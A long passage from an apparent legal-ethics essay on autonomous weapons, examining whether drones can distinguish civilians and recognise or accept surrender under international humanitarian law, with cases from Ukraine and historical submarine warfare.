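Suppose the man on the road is a farmer carrying a rifle. The camera has identified the rifle correctly, but owning one is not taking part in hostilities. Wood's *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that civilians in failed states and civil wars may need to be armed, and that they may look the same as the fighters and carry the same guns. A patrol can make the farmer put the rifle down, ask where he is going, check his story with the neighbours and see whether he is also carrying a radio or a map of the base. He may still lie, and some farmers fight part of the time. But once the patrol has the rifle, it can wait a few hours before deciding whether he is a fighter.

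A fighter without a uniform who is walking to market with empty hands poses the opposite problem. The ICRC's guidance would let an attacker kill him there if fighting is his continuous job, but nothing about his appearance shows that it is. A shouted challenge reveals little, because an experienced fighter will stop and be polite. A search can reveal more. American troops in Iraq and Afghanistan carried hand-held devices that compared a person's fingerprints and irises with records of suspects. A drone has to leave this man alone. That mistake kills no civilian that day, but it gives the army a reason to widen the target profile, perhaps to all men of fighting age near a certain house, which would kill civilians.

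In the third case, a boy of about ten is carrying a box of ammunition towards the sound of shooting. Software may correctly recognise the child, the box and his direction. If he is taking the box to a gun crew in action, he may be taking a direct part in hostilities, and the ICRC's guidance accepts that children can lose their protection in this way. If he found the box and means to sell the brass, he keeps his protection as a civilian. A soldier who reaches him can take the box and send him home, which removes the danger without anyone having to decide whether the law would have allowed shooting him.

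Of the three, the boy is the best case for intermediate responses, because disarming him works whatever the truth about him is. Challenging or searching the farmer or the plain-clothes fighter provides evidence, which may be poor.

### What a sensor reading leaves out

In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, a briefing paper for the Geneva talks, the anthropologist Suchman (2016) argues that machines cannot make these judgments because nobody can write them down as instructions. Programmers must specify exactly when a weapon should act, but the law has no definition of a civilian that they could turn into a recognition program. The Protocol essentially defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and the 1949 Convention relies on common sense. People can follow such rules because they interpret them on the spot. Soldiers call this situational awareness,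 and it includes understanding a place's politics and culture as well as the military position.

Suchman also reviews the technical substitutes. Cameras and heat sensors can detect that something is human. Recognising uniforms helps only where fighters wear them. Recognising faces or ways of walking requires either a database of known individuals or a profile of suspicious ones, and profiles produce false matches. She cites the American practice of "signature strikes", in which analysts looked for people whose behaviour matched a pattern they associated with terrorists, and writes that the practice was discredited because it was unreliable.

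Human Rights Watch emphasised the importance of understanding intentions in *Losing Humanity*, its 2012 report calling for a ban on autonomous weapons. It describes a mother chasing her two children, who are playing with toy guns near a soldier, and yelling at them to stop. The soldier can understand that she is afraid and that the children are playing. Human Rights Watch warns that an autonomous weapon might detect two armed people and a third running at it.

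Both texts predate software that can describe a scene in sentences. A current model could probably label the mother, the game and the toys correctly, so the claim in Suchman's paper that common sense is beyond computation now looks much less plausible. Her point about definitions is also somewhat weaker, because engineers no longer have to write a rule for every case. But cheap drones carry small computers that may recognise only a few kinds of object, and even an excellent interpreter can't extract facts that an overhead picture doesn't contain, such as whether the boy with the box is on his way to a gun crew or a scrap dealer.

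### A rule about attacks

Wood accepts that autonomous weapons have serious limitations but denies that these make them unlawful. He argues that distinction regulates attacks, and that a weapon itself breaks the rule only if nobody can direct it at a military target or limit its effects as the law requires. The sensible question is therefore where, when and against what a commander may use a particular machine.

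Most existing autonomous weapons attack tanks, radars, ships or missiles, so they need only recognise the object. Where armies wear uniforms, software has to match clothing, which machines can already do. Where fighters look like civilians, Wood wants the weapon to treat everybody as a civilian until they take part in the fighting, for example by pointing a rifle at soldiers. He notes that human soldiers cannot tell people apart by looking there either, and the law requires the same restraint of them. He concedes that lookouts, people who direct mortar fire by telephone, porters and bomb-layers can all take a direct part without making it obvious. A cautious program would spare them unless it had conclusive evidence. If a machine cannot do even this, the commander must not use it there but may use it elsewhere.

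This is a good answer to anyone who wants to ban all autonomous weapons on the grounds of distinction. It justifies using them among civilians only if their users are patient enough to keep following Wood's rule. Under that rule, the drone lets both the plain-clothes fighter and the boy with the box pass, and a commander who has lost men to hidden bombs may not accept that for long. Wood also argues separately that a robot should wound rather than kill, which would rule out many of the weapons he defends here.

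Wood is less convincing about weapons that make predictable mistakes. In his example, a commander wants to destroy an enemy headquarters where five to ten civilians work among the soldiers. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small drone with a gun would kill all the soldiers, whose uniforms it recognises well, and three to five of the civilians, because it mistakes mops and brooms for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood holds that using the drone does not breach distinction, because the commander has directed it at a military target and the civilians' deaths are incidental, as they would be with the bomb. He also argues that the drone itself cannot commit a breach, because it is not an agent and after launch carries out a process, as a shell does in flight.

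The drone is plainly better for the civilians than the bomb, and whether the law then obliges the commander to use it is a question about the choice of weapon. But the bomb kills cleaners because they are near the target, while the drone shoots them because they fit its target profile. A commander who ordered soldiers to shoot anyone in the building holding something long would struggle to call the dead cleaners incidental. Wood's conclusion depends on the bomb being the only alternative to the drone. Soldiers could shout at a man to drop what he was holding, and a man with a mop would drop it.

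Critics can also use his account of the shell in flight. If the attack is the human decision to launch, the duties to verify and to resolve doubt also apply at launch, when the commander has seen none of the people the drone will shoot. The commander can meet those duties only by choosing a place and time where he has good reason to think that nearly everyone who fits the profile is a fighter.

Wood also relies on the Rendulic rule, named after a German general tried at Nuremberg, under which courts judge a commander on the information reasonably available to him at the time. An infantryman in a trench can hear and see things that a pilot cannot, so the law requires more of the infantryman. Under the same rule, the user of a drone without a loudspeaker has to know less because he can gather less information with it. Taken alone, the rule would give armies a reason to buy weapons that cannot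 be used to question people. Critics of such weapons therefore also need the duty to choose suitable means, which counters that incentive.

### Which soldier to compare it with

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, reached a similar position in *"Out of the Loop"* (2013). They argue that even a weapon that is bad at telling fighters from civilians can be lawful where there are no civilians, as in some deserts or far out at sea. They also object to holding weapons to a standard of certainty that the law does not apply to people. On their reading, the law forbids an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. Engineers might have a weapon estimate its own doubt and let commanders set the level at which it holds fire, with a stricter setting for a town than for a desert. Setting that level amounts to choosing a probability threshold, and it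 has the same weakness, because somebody has to know how reliable the estimate is.

In *Beyond the Ban* (2022), Lena Trabucco and Kevin Jon Heller argue that critics compare machines with an imaginary soldier who is calm, perceptive and humane. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and sometimes vengeful, and they tend to see what they expect. A soldier might recognise the mother's fear in the Human Rights Watch example, but might miss it if he had not slept for two days and his friend had died the day before.

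The Iraqi checkpoint records support them. Those soldiers could use every intermediate response, and most of the people they killed were still civilians. Few people would defend a machine that judged as badly. But nearly all the incidents ended without a death, in part because the soldiers had milder steps to try first. A two-option drone guarding the same road would have had to let each of those cars through or destroy it. If it were set to guard against car bombs as strictly as the gunners did, it would have had to judge far more accurately than they did to kill as few people.

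The comparison with real soldiers answers, perhaps completely, the objection that machines judge badly. It is a much weaker answer to the objection that machines have too few options, because even a frightened nineteen-year-old soldier can use a loudspeaker and a searchlight to learn things that a drone cannot.

### Waiting instead of asking

In *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009), Ronald Arkin argues that a robot need not protect itself when it is unsure of its target, so it has no reason to fire before identifying it. He also hopes that machines will avoid the human habit of making new information fit expectations. His example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Some of the crew reported that the aircraft was descending towards them while the ship's system showed it climbing.

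Arkin's robot can delay shooting, but on its own it cannot ask questions. Whether waiting makes up for that depends on how quickly people show who they are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 100 men on a road are fighters. Suppose also that each fighter does something unmistakable, such as aiming at the position, once an hour on average, at random moments, and that civilians never do. The share of fighters who have not yet revealed themselves after *t* hours is then e^(−*t*). About 8 of the 50 fighters have revealed themselves after ten minutes, about 20 after half an hour, and 47 or 48 after three hours.

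In the earlier example of a shouted warning, a man who stopped had a 25 per cent chance of being a fighter. A drone would have to watch a man do nothing suspicious for 66 minutes before it could put the chance that low. A small quadcopter's battery usually lasts about half that long. A larger aircraft can stay up all day, and small drones can work in relay, so how long a force can watch someone depends partly on money.

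Waiting is a slow way to clear innocent people, but a weapon that ignores everyone by default does not need to clear them. It only needs to be right about the people it attacks, and waiting can give it better evidence about them. Aiming at soldiers is much stronger evidence that a man is a fighter than ignoring a shout, which in the earlier example still left a one-in-eight chance that he was a civilian. If the drone holds fire until it detects conduct like aiming at soldiers, Arkin's argument protects civilians well without any intermediate response. The soldiers below bear some of the risk, because a fighter may first reveal himself by shooting at them.

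Waiting helps with the farmer carrying a rifle, because sooner or later he will put the gun down and start digging, or point it at somebody. Even gunfire needs interpreting, since people also fire rifles at weddings. The plain-clothes fighter may do nothing revealing for days. Watching the boy reveals where the ammunition was going only when it arrives. By then the gun crew has it, and the boy has finished his part in the fighting and is legally protected again.

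Waiting helps only if the weapon can use what it observes. A landmine gains nothing from waiting thirty years, because its target profile is a weight on a plate, and a child's foot meets it as well as a soldier's. The drones that reportedly killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut seem to have been more like the mine than like Arkin's robot. If their maker described them accurately, nothing a person did in the chosen area could stop him from matching the target profile, so more time would only have let the drones find more people.

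Engineers could include conduct in the profile, so that it matches "person aiming a weapon at our position" instead of just "person". They could also let the software adapt to what it encounters, but then the user knows less about what it will attack, and Castellanos-Jankiewicz already describes many AI-enabled weapons as black boxes. A profile based on conduct and fixed before launch would mostly avoid this problem. But it would need better sensors and software than a profile that matches any human shape, and armies that buy drones by the hundred thousand have a reason to prefer the cheaper option.

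### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On the morning of 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. Citing the emergency service, Шподарева (2026) reported two dead and nine injured that day in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*. The death toll later rose to three. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

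The claim that software had picked the target comes from a New York Times investigation of 24 August, based on interviews with Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the investigators who examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises their reasons. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing drone, and flew in a group of about six, none of which was sending radio signals. The drones carried cameras and small Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars, but had no antennas for contact with an operator. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so the experts could examine its stored images of the terrain and code that, they said, showed what kinds of target it could recognise and attack.

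According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, people chose the petrol station, and the drone's software was to choose which object to hit there. Its makers had trained the software to recognise objects such as propane tanks. The drone failed to clear a building on the way and killed three people, whom neither the operators nor the software appears to have selected.

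The radio silence is good evidence that nobody was steering at the end, but it would also fit a drone following a stored route to fixed coordinates, so the claim that software selected the target rests mainly on the code. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters the wreckage of two other drones, but the wreckage of the one that killed does not appear in the article. Because it crashed early, what it would have hit is inferred from its training. Despite these gaps, and although nearly all the evidence comes from one side in the war, it is much better than the evidence for the Bakhmut test, because investigators had hardware and code to examine and there were earlier signs. Three days before the strike, 24 Канал's *Россияне начали массово применять в Запорожье автономные дроны "Молния" с ИИ* (2026) reported a warning from Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister, that Russia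 had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defence, told the Times that "machines are making decisions to strike". The machine probably chose the aim point but not the petrol station itself. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its use makes it a military one, and whoever programmed the flight had to judge which it was. If they got it wrong, they breached the principle of distinction before take-off.

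The deaths are therefore weak evidence that machines mistake civilians for fighters, but they are relevant to the worry that a weapon may attack without flagging any uncertainty. A profile for recognising propane tanks can identify every tank correctly without checking who is standing beside it. Waiting for the people below to move away was hardly possible either, because a fixed-wing drone cannot hover. A pilot with a live picture might have steered round the building or broken off the attack, though Russian pilots with live pictures have also killed many civilians.

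Ukraine said that Russia had been testing such drones over Zaporizhzhia since May, Meduza reports. Ten years earlier, Suchman drew on the computer scientist David Parnas to argue that simulations can show that a program follows its instructions, but not that the instructions will suit the real world. Showing this takes repeated trials in conditions close to actual use. She considered such trials impossible for complex weapons with deadly consequences, but if Ukraine's account is right, Russia was running them over an inhabited city.

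## Surrender to a weapon that cannot take prisoners

An enemy soldier in uniform carrying a rifle is easy to distinguish from a civilian, and good software may identify him correctly every time. If he drops the rifle and raises his hands, the law forbids anyone to shoot him, even though he is still an enemy soldier in uniform. A patrol would search him and walk him to the rear. A drone has to detect his surrender, and even then it cannot take him prisoner.

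The philosopher Robert Sparrow gave this problem its first long treatment in *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015). He assumes that autonomous weapons can tell military targets from civilian ones, at least in some kinds of war, and asks whether they could also recognise surrender. He discusses whether they could *accept* a surrender mainly in a footnote, but for a weapon that cannot detain anyone, that footnote matters more than the rest of the article.

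### Three intentions

Sparrow suggests that a machine might find enemy soldiers by looking for any heat source the size of a human body within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a gun. That would not show whether a soldier had let go of the gun, left cover and put his hands up. To recognise surrender, a machine has to identify what people are doing as well as whether they are enemy soldiers.

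The signs of surrender also vary between countries and kinds of military unit, and two armies may disagree about which ones count. Sparrow concludes that recognising surrender means recognising three intentions. The soldier intends to stop fighting and put himself under the enemy's control, he intends the enemy to see this, and he intends to make it so plain that an enemy who missed it would be negligent or unreasonable. The third intention matters because surrender resembles a promise, in that a soldier surrenders by giving the sign sincerely and in the right circumstances. A soldier who mutters "I give up" in an empty trench has only the first intention. If he waves a grey rag from a cellar at night, he may have the first two, but an enemy who shot him might have a fair excuse.

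Wood replies in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* that the law requires no mind-reading, because it protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender" and so leaves it to him to make that intention clear. According to the ICRC's commentary, soldiers usually do this by laying down their arms and raising their hands, showing a white flag, or calling out. A soldier who keeps firing under a white flag gets no protection. The lawyer Buchan proposes a three-part test in *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law* that also relies mostly on conduct. It asks whether the person has done something that clearly shows he will no longer fight, whether the enemy could reasonably notice it in the circumstances, and whether he has submitted unconditionally to his captor's authority.

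Wood's argument is stronger when the gesture is an ordinary one. A machine that holds fire whenever it detects empty, raised hands doesn't need to infer what the soldier is thinking. But Sparrow's third intention reveals a difficulty for the soldier. He can guess what infantry will understand, but when he faces a quadcopter he doesn't know whether a human is watching, whether the camera works in the dark or whether the software can recognise raised hands. Calling out is useless if it has no microphone. Nobody has told him which signs the machine recognises, so he can hardly make his surrender unmistakable to it.

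### When the surrender is a trick

The ICRC's casebook classes feigned surrender as perfidy, the abuse of protections under the laws of war to deceive an enemy. If soldiers pretend to surrender and then open fire, their enemies will stop trusting raised hands. Soldiers may therefore attack people whose surrender they reasonably conclude is a trick, and Sparrow thinks a robot would have to make the same judgment.

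He gives the example of a unit that surrenders, waits for the robot to break off its attack and starts shooting. The robot can probably recognise that as perfidy, but a second surrender by the same unit is harder to judge. Before attacking, the robot would have to be very confident that the first surrender was deliberately false and that the second has the same motive. But if the robot accepted every surrender, soldiers could raise their hands whenever it arrived and resume fighting when it left. Others might never find out unless the robot recorded or transmitted what happened.

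A robot could avoid most of this by never using the permission to attack people suspected of faking surrender. Soldiers need that permission because a false surrender can kill them, a risk the robot doesn't face. Its designers could have it hold fire on anyone with empty, raised hands and treat him as a fighter again if he reached for a weapon. The law already protects a surrendering person only as long as he abstains from hostile acts and does not try to escape. Under this rule the robot doesn't have to judge whether a surrender is sincere, but some fighters will get away, and they may later kill someone.

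### How often a machine may be wrong

Sparrow offers three standards for a machine's reliability. The lowest is the performance of actual soldiers, who sometimes miss a surrender and sometimes don't bother to look for one. The middle standard is what we may reasonably expect of soldiers, that they make every reasonable effort to check for surrender. The highest is near perfection, on the grounds that a person who has surrendered has a right not to be attacked.

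Suppose, to invent some numbers, that soldiers in real battles recognise 80 of every 100 surrenders and would recognise 95 if they all made every reasonable effort. A machine that recognises 85 meets the lowest standard, because it spares five people whom real soldiers would have shot. It fails the middle standard, because it kills ten whom conscientious soldiers would have spared. People who judge the rules of war by their results should welcome the machine, but those who think each surrendering soldier has a claim on his attacker will want at least the middle standard. In Sparrow's words, that standard means only that "we do not owe surrendered combatants any less" when a robot does the fighting. Sparrow thinks one could also argue for near perfection, since machines have no obvious upper limit on what they can perceive, but he doesn't choose among the three standards.

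The lowest standard is hard to apply because nobody knows how often soldiers miss a surrender, and most of the people who could report it are dead. The highest standard is hard to verify because testers would need about 3,000 realistic trials without a single miss to show with 95 per cent confidence that a weapon misses fewer than one surrender in 1,000. An exhausted soldier may fail to understand a man who can raise only one arm, but a software fault that caused the same mistake could repeat it in every drone that ran the software.

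The middle standard is the most defensible minimum, but how much it demands depends on whether the conscientious soldier is imagined as a pilot or an infantryman. Under the Rendulic rule, courts expect less of a pilot because an infantryman can see more. A drone with a poor camera easily passes if compared with a pilot, but most cheap drones fail if compared with a soldier at the edge of the trench. Sparrow's reason for the standard favours the comparison with the infantryman, since the person surrendering is owed the same whichever weapon the army chose to send.

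### What machines can recognise now

In 2015 Sparrow wrote that even the best computer vision could not reliably recognise objects in real time from a moving machine in natural light and varied surroundings. He thought recognising surrender might remain difficult for decades. The first judgment is now out of date. Even the cheap Russian drones over Zaporizhzhia carried software for recognising objects. Ordinary programs can also estimate the position of a person's limbs from video, so a man with raised, empty hands should no longer be hard to recognise in a clear picture.

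Published evidence about surrender is weaker. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) included basic signs of surrender among recognition tasks that it rated "easy to difficult, but not impossible", but its simple example was a standard algorithm finding the Red Cross on a military hospital's tents and trucks. In 2025 Wood went further and wrote that machines can reliably recognise people laying down their arms and raising their hands, and that some weapons already do. He supports this with two 2015 reports about South Korean sentry guns, but he writes in a note only that the guns "are claimed" to have the ability. The claim also concerns a fixed gun, so it is weak evidence of what a quadcopter could recognise over a smoky trench.

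Software that recognises surrender can err on the side of sparing people and still miss few targets. Suppose a weapon meets 1,000 soldiers, 20 of whom are surrendering. The software detects 19 of them and wrongly detects a surrender in 2 per cent of the other 980. The weapon spares about 39 people, roughly half of whom were still fighting, but it misses only one target in fifty. If real error rates were similar, an army would have little justification for leaving the software out.

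Raised hands are also the easiest case to recognise. An unconscious soldier has the same protection but cannot signal. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019), a policy note from a British arms-control group, says that the duty to verify targets covers the wounded and the shipwrecked as well as those who surrender. *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023) proposes that autonomous weapons use their sensors to recognise wounded, surrendering and unarmed people by their condition, which would shift responsibility from the person who needs protection to the attacker. The principle is sensible but hard to apply, because a motionless body on a thermal camera may belong to someone who is unconscious, hiding or waiting to shoot.

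### Nobody to surrender to

In a footnote on accepting surrender, which he credits to a conversation with the Australian defence scientist Shane Dunn, Sparrow considers a weapon that cannot take anyone into custody. Soldiers who know this can surrender to it to protect themselves from attack, without losing anything in the longer run. If no manned unit is near enough to take them prisoner, Sparrow thinks they may rightfully take up arms again after a reasonable time. The attacker, who also knows this, may come to suspect that every surrender to such a weapon is a trick, which Sparrow says would be disastrous.

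Captivity makes surrender believable because few soldiers would accept it just to fake a surrender. Suppose 10 of the 100 soldiers in a position want to stop fighting. If a patrol arrives, those ten raise their hands and perhaps one other man does so as a trick, since few of the rest want to spend years in a camp. Ten of the eleven are sincere. If a drone arrives instead, and everyone knows that it spares people with raised hands and then leaves, most of the others have good reason to raise their hands too. If 80 of them do, only 10 of the 90 people with raised hands are sincere. Better software would not help the drone tell them apart, because they are all making the same gesture.

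Human operators have this problem too. Noone (2026), in *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line*, describes an attack on five Russian soldiers who had taken up position in small buildings north of Dobropillya, in eastern Ukraine. Operators killed them with three aerial and two ground vehicles, each carrying a heavy machine gun, and no Ukrainian infantry took part. An operator with a good picture could have recognised raised hands, but somebody else would have had to search and guard the men. In other cases, Ukrainian operators have led surrendering soldiers back to Ukrainian lines, which is possible only when those lines are close enough.

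The attacker therefore faces a dilemma. On one view, which Sparrow finds in the work of the military ethicist Stephen Coleman, soldiers can surrender only if a unit capable of accepting their surrender is present. Nobody could then surrender to a lone drone, so it would not need to recognise attempts. But the soldiers it found could save themselves only by escaping, which comes close to denying quarter. If soldiers can surrender to a lone drone, it has to let them go, and they may well return to the fight soon.

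### Articles 40 and 41

Article 40 of Additional Protocol I bans denying quarter. Article 41 bans attacks on anyone the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as hors de combat. A person qualifies if he is in the enemy's power, clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or is too wounded or sick to defend himself. Any one of these is enough, according to a passage from the official commentary on the Case Matrix Network's website, so he is protected once he raises his hands, before anyone has taken hold of him. DCAF, a Geneva centre concerned with the governance of armed forces, likewise describes two duties, to accept a surrender and to protect those who have clearly signalled one.

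Some lawyers nevertheless argue that a surrender has no effect if the enemy cannot feasibly accept it. *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (Articles of War, 2023), by William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American officers who teach law, describes two views. On the strict view, ground troops can never surrender to an aircraft, because its crew cannot take them into custody. On the predominant view, whether they can surrender depends on the circumstances. The officers hold the second view, and compare a drone that leads a Russian soldier to Ukrainian lines with a single infantryman sent out to fetch him. They don't think the drone has to be armed.

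Their comparison works because an operator is watching and there are Ukrainian troops at the end of the walk. Without either, the user of an autonomous weapon might claim, even on the predominant view, that nobody could have accepted the surrender. The US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* could encourage this claim. In Articles of War's *Surrender as a Weapon* (2026), Brian Jones, another officer who teaches law, quotes its rule that the feasibility of accepting a surrender depends on whether a force can take custody of people, not on whether it can care for them afterwards. Jones imagines an enemy that orders tens of thousands of soldiers to surrender at once to swamp the American army. The army could not turn them away or abandon them, however few guards and trucks it had. A force that sent only machines might argue that it could not take custody at all, and so might owe less than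 a force that sent too few people.

The third paragraph of Article 41 deals with almost the same situation but gives a different answer. When prisoners fall into an enemy's power under "unusual conditions of combat" that prevent their evacuation, the captor must release them and take all feasible precautions for their safety. The drafters were thinking of a long-range patrol that could not send prisoners back. The U.S. Army's 1956 field manual already prohibited commanders from killing prisoners who slowed them down, even on commando operations.

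A drone that cannot take prisoners is in much the same position as the patrol. If the man below it is in its user's power, paragraph 3 requires his release. If he isn't, paragraph 2 still protects him because he has clearly expressed an intention to surrender. Only the strict view of feasibility leaves him open to attack, and that view fits poorly with a text that protects people from the moment they signal surrender. On the better reading, the law already requires the drone to leave him alone.

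This means that a weapon that cannot detain people is never *forced* to kill someone who surrenders, which helps defenders of such weapons. The fourth premise, that law or morality forbids avoidable killing, is strongest here, and the weapon can comply by observing or ignoring the person. The attacker takes no prisoner, but the person who surrendered survives.

The first of three remaining difficulties is the word "unusual". A patrol deep in enemy territory is an exception, but an army that holds kilometres of front with machines routinely has no one there to take prisoners. It would be odd if such an army could rely for years on a rule made for emergencies. This suggests that the army should plan to have people near enough to collect prisoners, but it does not make it lawful to shoot the man.

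A surrendered soldier also has to be safe after release, when he must walk away through an area where other weapons may be looking for anyone in his uniform. Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte ask how an operator would tell friendly units not to attack him, and there may be no way to tell autonomous weapons that are out of radio contact. Walking away could also look like an attempt to escape, which would end his protection, so the software would have to treat leaving as part of the release.

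The last difficulty is the attacker's motive for honouring a surrender. Sparrow writes that surrender saves the lives of those who give up, and also of soldiers on the winning side who would have died if the fight had gone on. He thinks the second benefit gives armies an especially strong practical reason to honour surrender. An attacker with only machines in the fight gets much less of that benefit. Commanders in that position are being asked to let enemy soldiers go to save a few drones, and they will be tempted to take the strict view.

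Even Wood concedes, in a note, that a weapon guaranteeing the death of every enemy fighter would breach Article 40. Autonomous weapons therefore arguably need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are hors de combat, unless their users deploy them so that the question does not arise. His example is a single strike, with no second attack that could hit people wounded by the first. One explosive quadcopter might satisfy that condition, but ten in the same field might not, because the second could hit a man whom the first had wounded. Kokhanovskyy was boasting about the drones near Bakhmut as a salesman, not giving orders as a commander, but an army that used such drones because they killed everyone in the chosen area would come close to denying quarter.

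### Tight and long leashes

Sparrow does not think that every weapon has to recognise surrender. Suppose a submarine fires a torpedo at an enemy warship, and the ship signals surrender before the torpedo hits. An American Mk 48 may take up to forty minutes to reach a target at its maximum range. If nobody can call the torpedo back, the ship's destruction is a tragedy but not a war crime, because the target was legitimate when the crew fired. The crew were responsible for checking for signs of surrender, and they did so before launch.

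Sparrow describes an autonomous weapon as being on a *tight leash* when it chooses among a few targets that its user is observing at launch and reaches them soon afterwards. A weapon on a *long leash* may loiter for hours or months and attack targets that nobody had picked out when it set off. His example is an uncrewed submarine sent to attack all military shipping in a wide area. Its user doesn't know which ships it will meet or whether they have surrendered.

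An invented example shows how much the time since the user last looked can matter. Suppose soldiers in a battered position surrender at random moments, at a rate of 2 per cent an hour. A weapon that strikes one minute after its user last looked has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of hitting someone who has surrendered in between. Sparrow notes that the risk does not keep growing in proportion to time, because captors take surrendered soldiers away. If they do so after an hour on average, about 2 per cent of the soldiers the weapon could meet twelve hours into its patrol have surrendered. But if the weapon is the only force there, nobody takes them away, and if they stay where they are the share is 21 per cent and still rising. Failing to recognise surrender is therefore more dangerous when the weapon cannot take prisoners.

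One defence of the long leash is that the person who launches the weapon accepts responsibility for the risk, which is permissible if it is low enough. Sparrow replies that the duty to take precautions may be owed to each person under attack, in which case a calculation about the average target does not satisfy it. He adds that releasing such a weapon may also amount to denying quarter, depending on whether the rule only forbids intentionally ruling out surrender or also requires armies to preserve the opportunity for it. The distinction matters for a commander who wishes his drone could recognise raised hands but launches it knowing that it can't.

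Wood treats the launch as the attack, which makes the commander's conduct harder to defend. Sparrow argues that if launching a weapon means attacking everything it might hit, the chance of attacking someone who has surrendered rises with the number of possible targets. The commander could reply that the machine made its own attacks, but then nobody would be responsible for them. Wood rejects this reply because he denies that machines are agents. He can still appeal to the Rendulic rule, but a commander who sends a weapon to search for targets for twelve hours over a collapsing front knows that some of the soldiers it finds will have given up.

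Mines are an uncomfortable precedent for both sides. A 1907 convention bans free-floating contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour, so states have already limited how long a weapon may operate without human control. Yet anti-tank mines and tethered naval mines remain legal, and they cannot recognise surrender either. Sparrow says he is undecided. He could accept a weapon that operates alone for a long time if the risk were low enough, but he still feels it is wrong to launch something that might strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

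How long a weapon travels after launch may matter less than whether anyone examined the target first. A torpedo can run for longer than a small quadcopter can fly, but the crew that fired it have examined the ship it is heading for. Ten minutes after take-off, the quadcopter may find men nobody has seen. A rule that limited only flight time would therefore miss much of the danger.

### Beacons, permission and safer places

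Sparrow also considers ways round the problem, including a *surrender beacon*, a device that transmits an internationally agreed signal telling autonomous weapons not to attack. He can imagine armies fitting beacons to ships, aircraft and armoured vehicles, but finds it harder to imagine every infantry soldier carrying one and wildly implausible that insurgents would. Beacons would also solve the problem only if weapons were allowed to ignore every other sign of surrender. A soldier standing in the open with his hands up could then be a lawful target because he had lost his beacon or its battery was flat. Sparrow considers it debatable whether that would be acceptable.

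A radio beacon for signalling surrender probably makes more sense as an additional signal for darkness and smoke than as the main one, since software can now recognise raised hands in a clear picture. The beacon would have to get through the radio jamming that encourages armies to use autonomous drones, and an unconscious soldier could not switch it on. It also wouldn't make false surrender harder, since pressing a button is as easy as raising one's hands. Giving each beacon its own identity code might help a little, because a weapon could then recognise someone who had recently surrendered more than once.

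A second remedy is to make the weapon request human permission to attack. Sparrow points out that it would have to do so before every attack, because a machine that had overlooked a surrender would not flag any uncertainty. It would then no longer be an autonomous weapon, and it could not work without a radio link or in fights too fast for people to follow. The Zaporizhzhia drone had no antenna, so it could not have requested permission. Staples (2026), in *The AI drone that killed on its own*, warns that nothing prevents somebody from training the next one to attack people. Where a link exists, requiring permission is a good remedy for failures to recognise surrender, but an operator who recognises one still cannot take the person prisoner remotely.

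Armies could also restrict what the weapon attacks. If it fired only at people who were firing, it would hardly ever hit anyone who had surrendered. Sparrow expects that soldiers would soon learn to stop shooting whenever it was overhead, which they may lawfully do. He grants that a machine that could silence enemy guns just by circling would be useful, but it could not attack troops who were moving or holding a position. The restriction also suits a drone that cannot take prisoners, because the drone would leave people alone by default and nobody would have to surrender to it to survive. Arming the machine with less-lethal weapons would reduce the danger but not remove it.

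Sparrow would prefer to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of warfare where surrender is rare or easy to recognise. A tank crew typically surrenders by turning the turret to the rear, opening the hatches and climbing out on top or standing beside the vehicle. Ships use flags and lights. A submarine can surface under a white flag, and one that is still submerged is unlikely to have surrendered, so he sees few problems with the American CAPTOR mine, a moored torpedo designed to attack only submerged submarines. In air combat, he says, there is no widely agreed way to surrender. Wood mentions that pilots can waggle their wings, but adds that visual signals are often outdated when aircraft fight beyond each other's sight.

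This is the most practical of the remedies, but its drawbacks are greatest for the weapons the five-premise argument is about. Sparrow considers surrender hardest to recognise among infantry and irregular fighters in towns and jungles. Cheap drones now hunt soldiers on foot, who can't signal surrender by turning a turret round as a tank crew can.

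## Submarines, helicopters and drones that could not take prisoners

For more than a century, people have commanded weapons that could kill an enemy but could not easily take him prisoner. Submarine captains, helicopter pilots and drone operators had the human judgement that critics say autonomous weapons lack. When they killed people who had given up, or who had never fought, autonomy cannot have been the reason. They may have killed because their weapons gave them few other options, but they may also have done so because of an order, a lack of troops nearby or a wish to kill.

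### Visit, search and a place of safety

By long custom, a warship that met an enemy merchant ship followed steps much like escalation of force. The warship's captain signalled the merchant ship to stop, sent sailors to search it and, if he had the right to seize it, left some of them aboard to sail it to port. He could sink it only in exceptional cases, after taking everybody off.

A cruiser had the people and the space to take prisoners, but a submarine had a few dozen crew and barely enough bunks for them. It also had to surface to search a ship, where a single shell might sink it. In February 1915 Germany declared the waters around Britain a war zone. It announced that it would destroy every enemy merchant ship it found there, although it might not always be able to save the crews and passengers.

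A treaty signed in Washington in 1922 took the most radical approach, banning all submarine attacks on merchant shipping. Its signatories recognised that submarines could not in practice carry out such attacks without breaking the rules that protected civilians. This reasoning is very close to the five-premise argument, with submarines in place of drones. France never ratified the treaty, and it never took effect.

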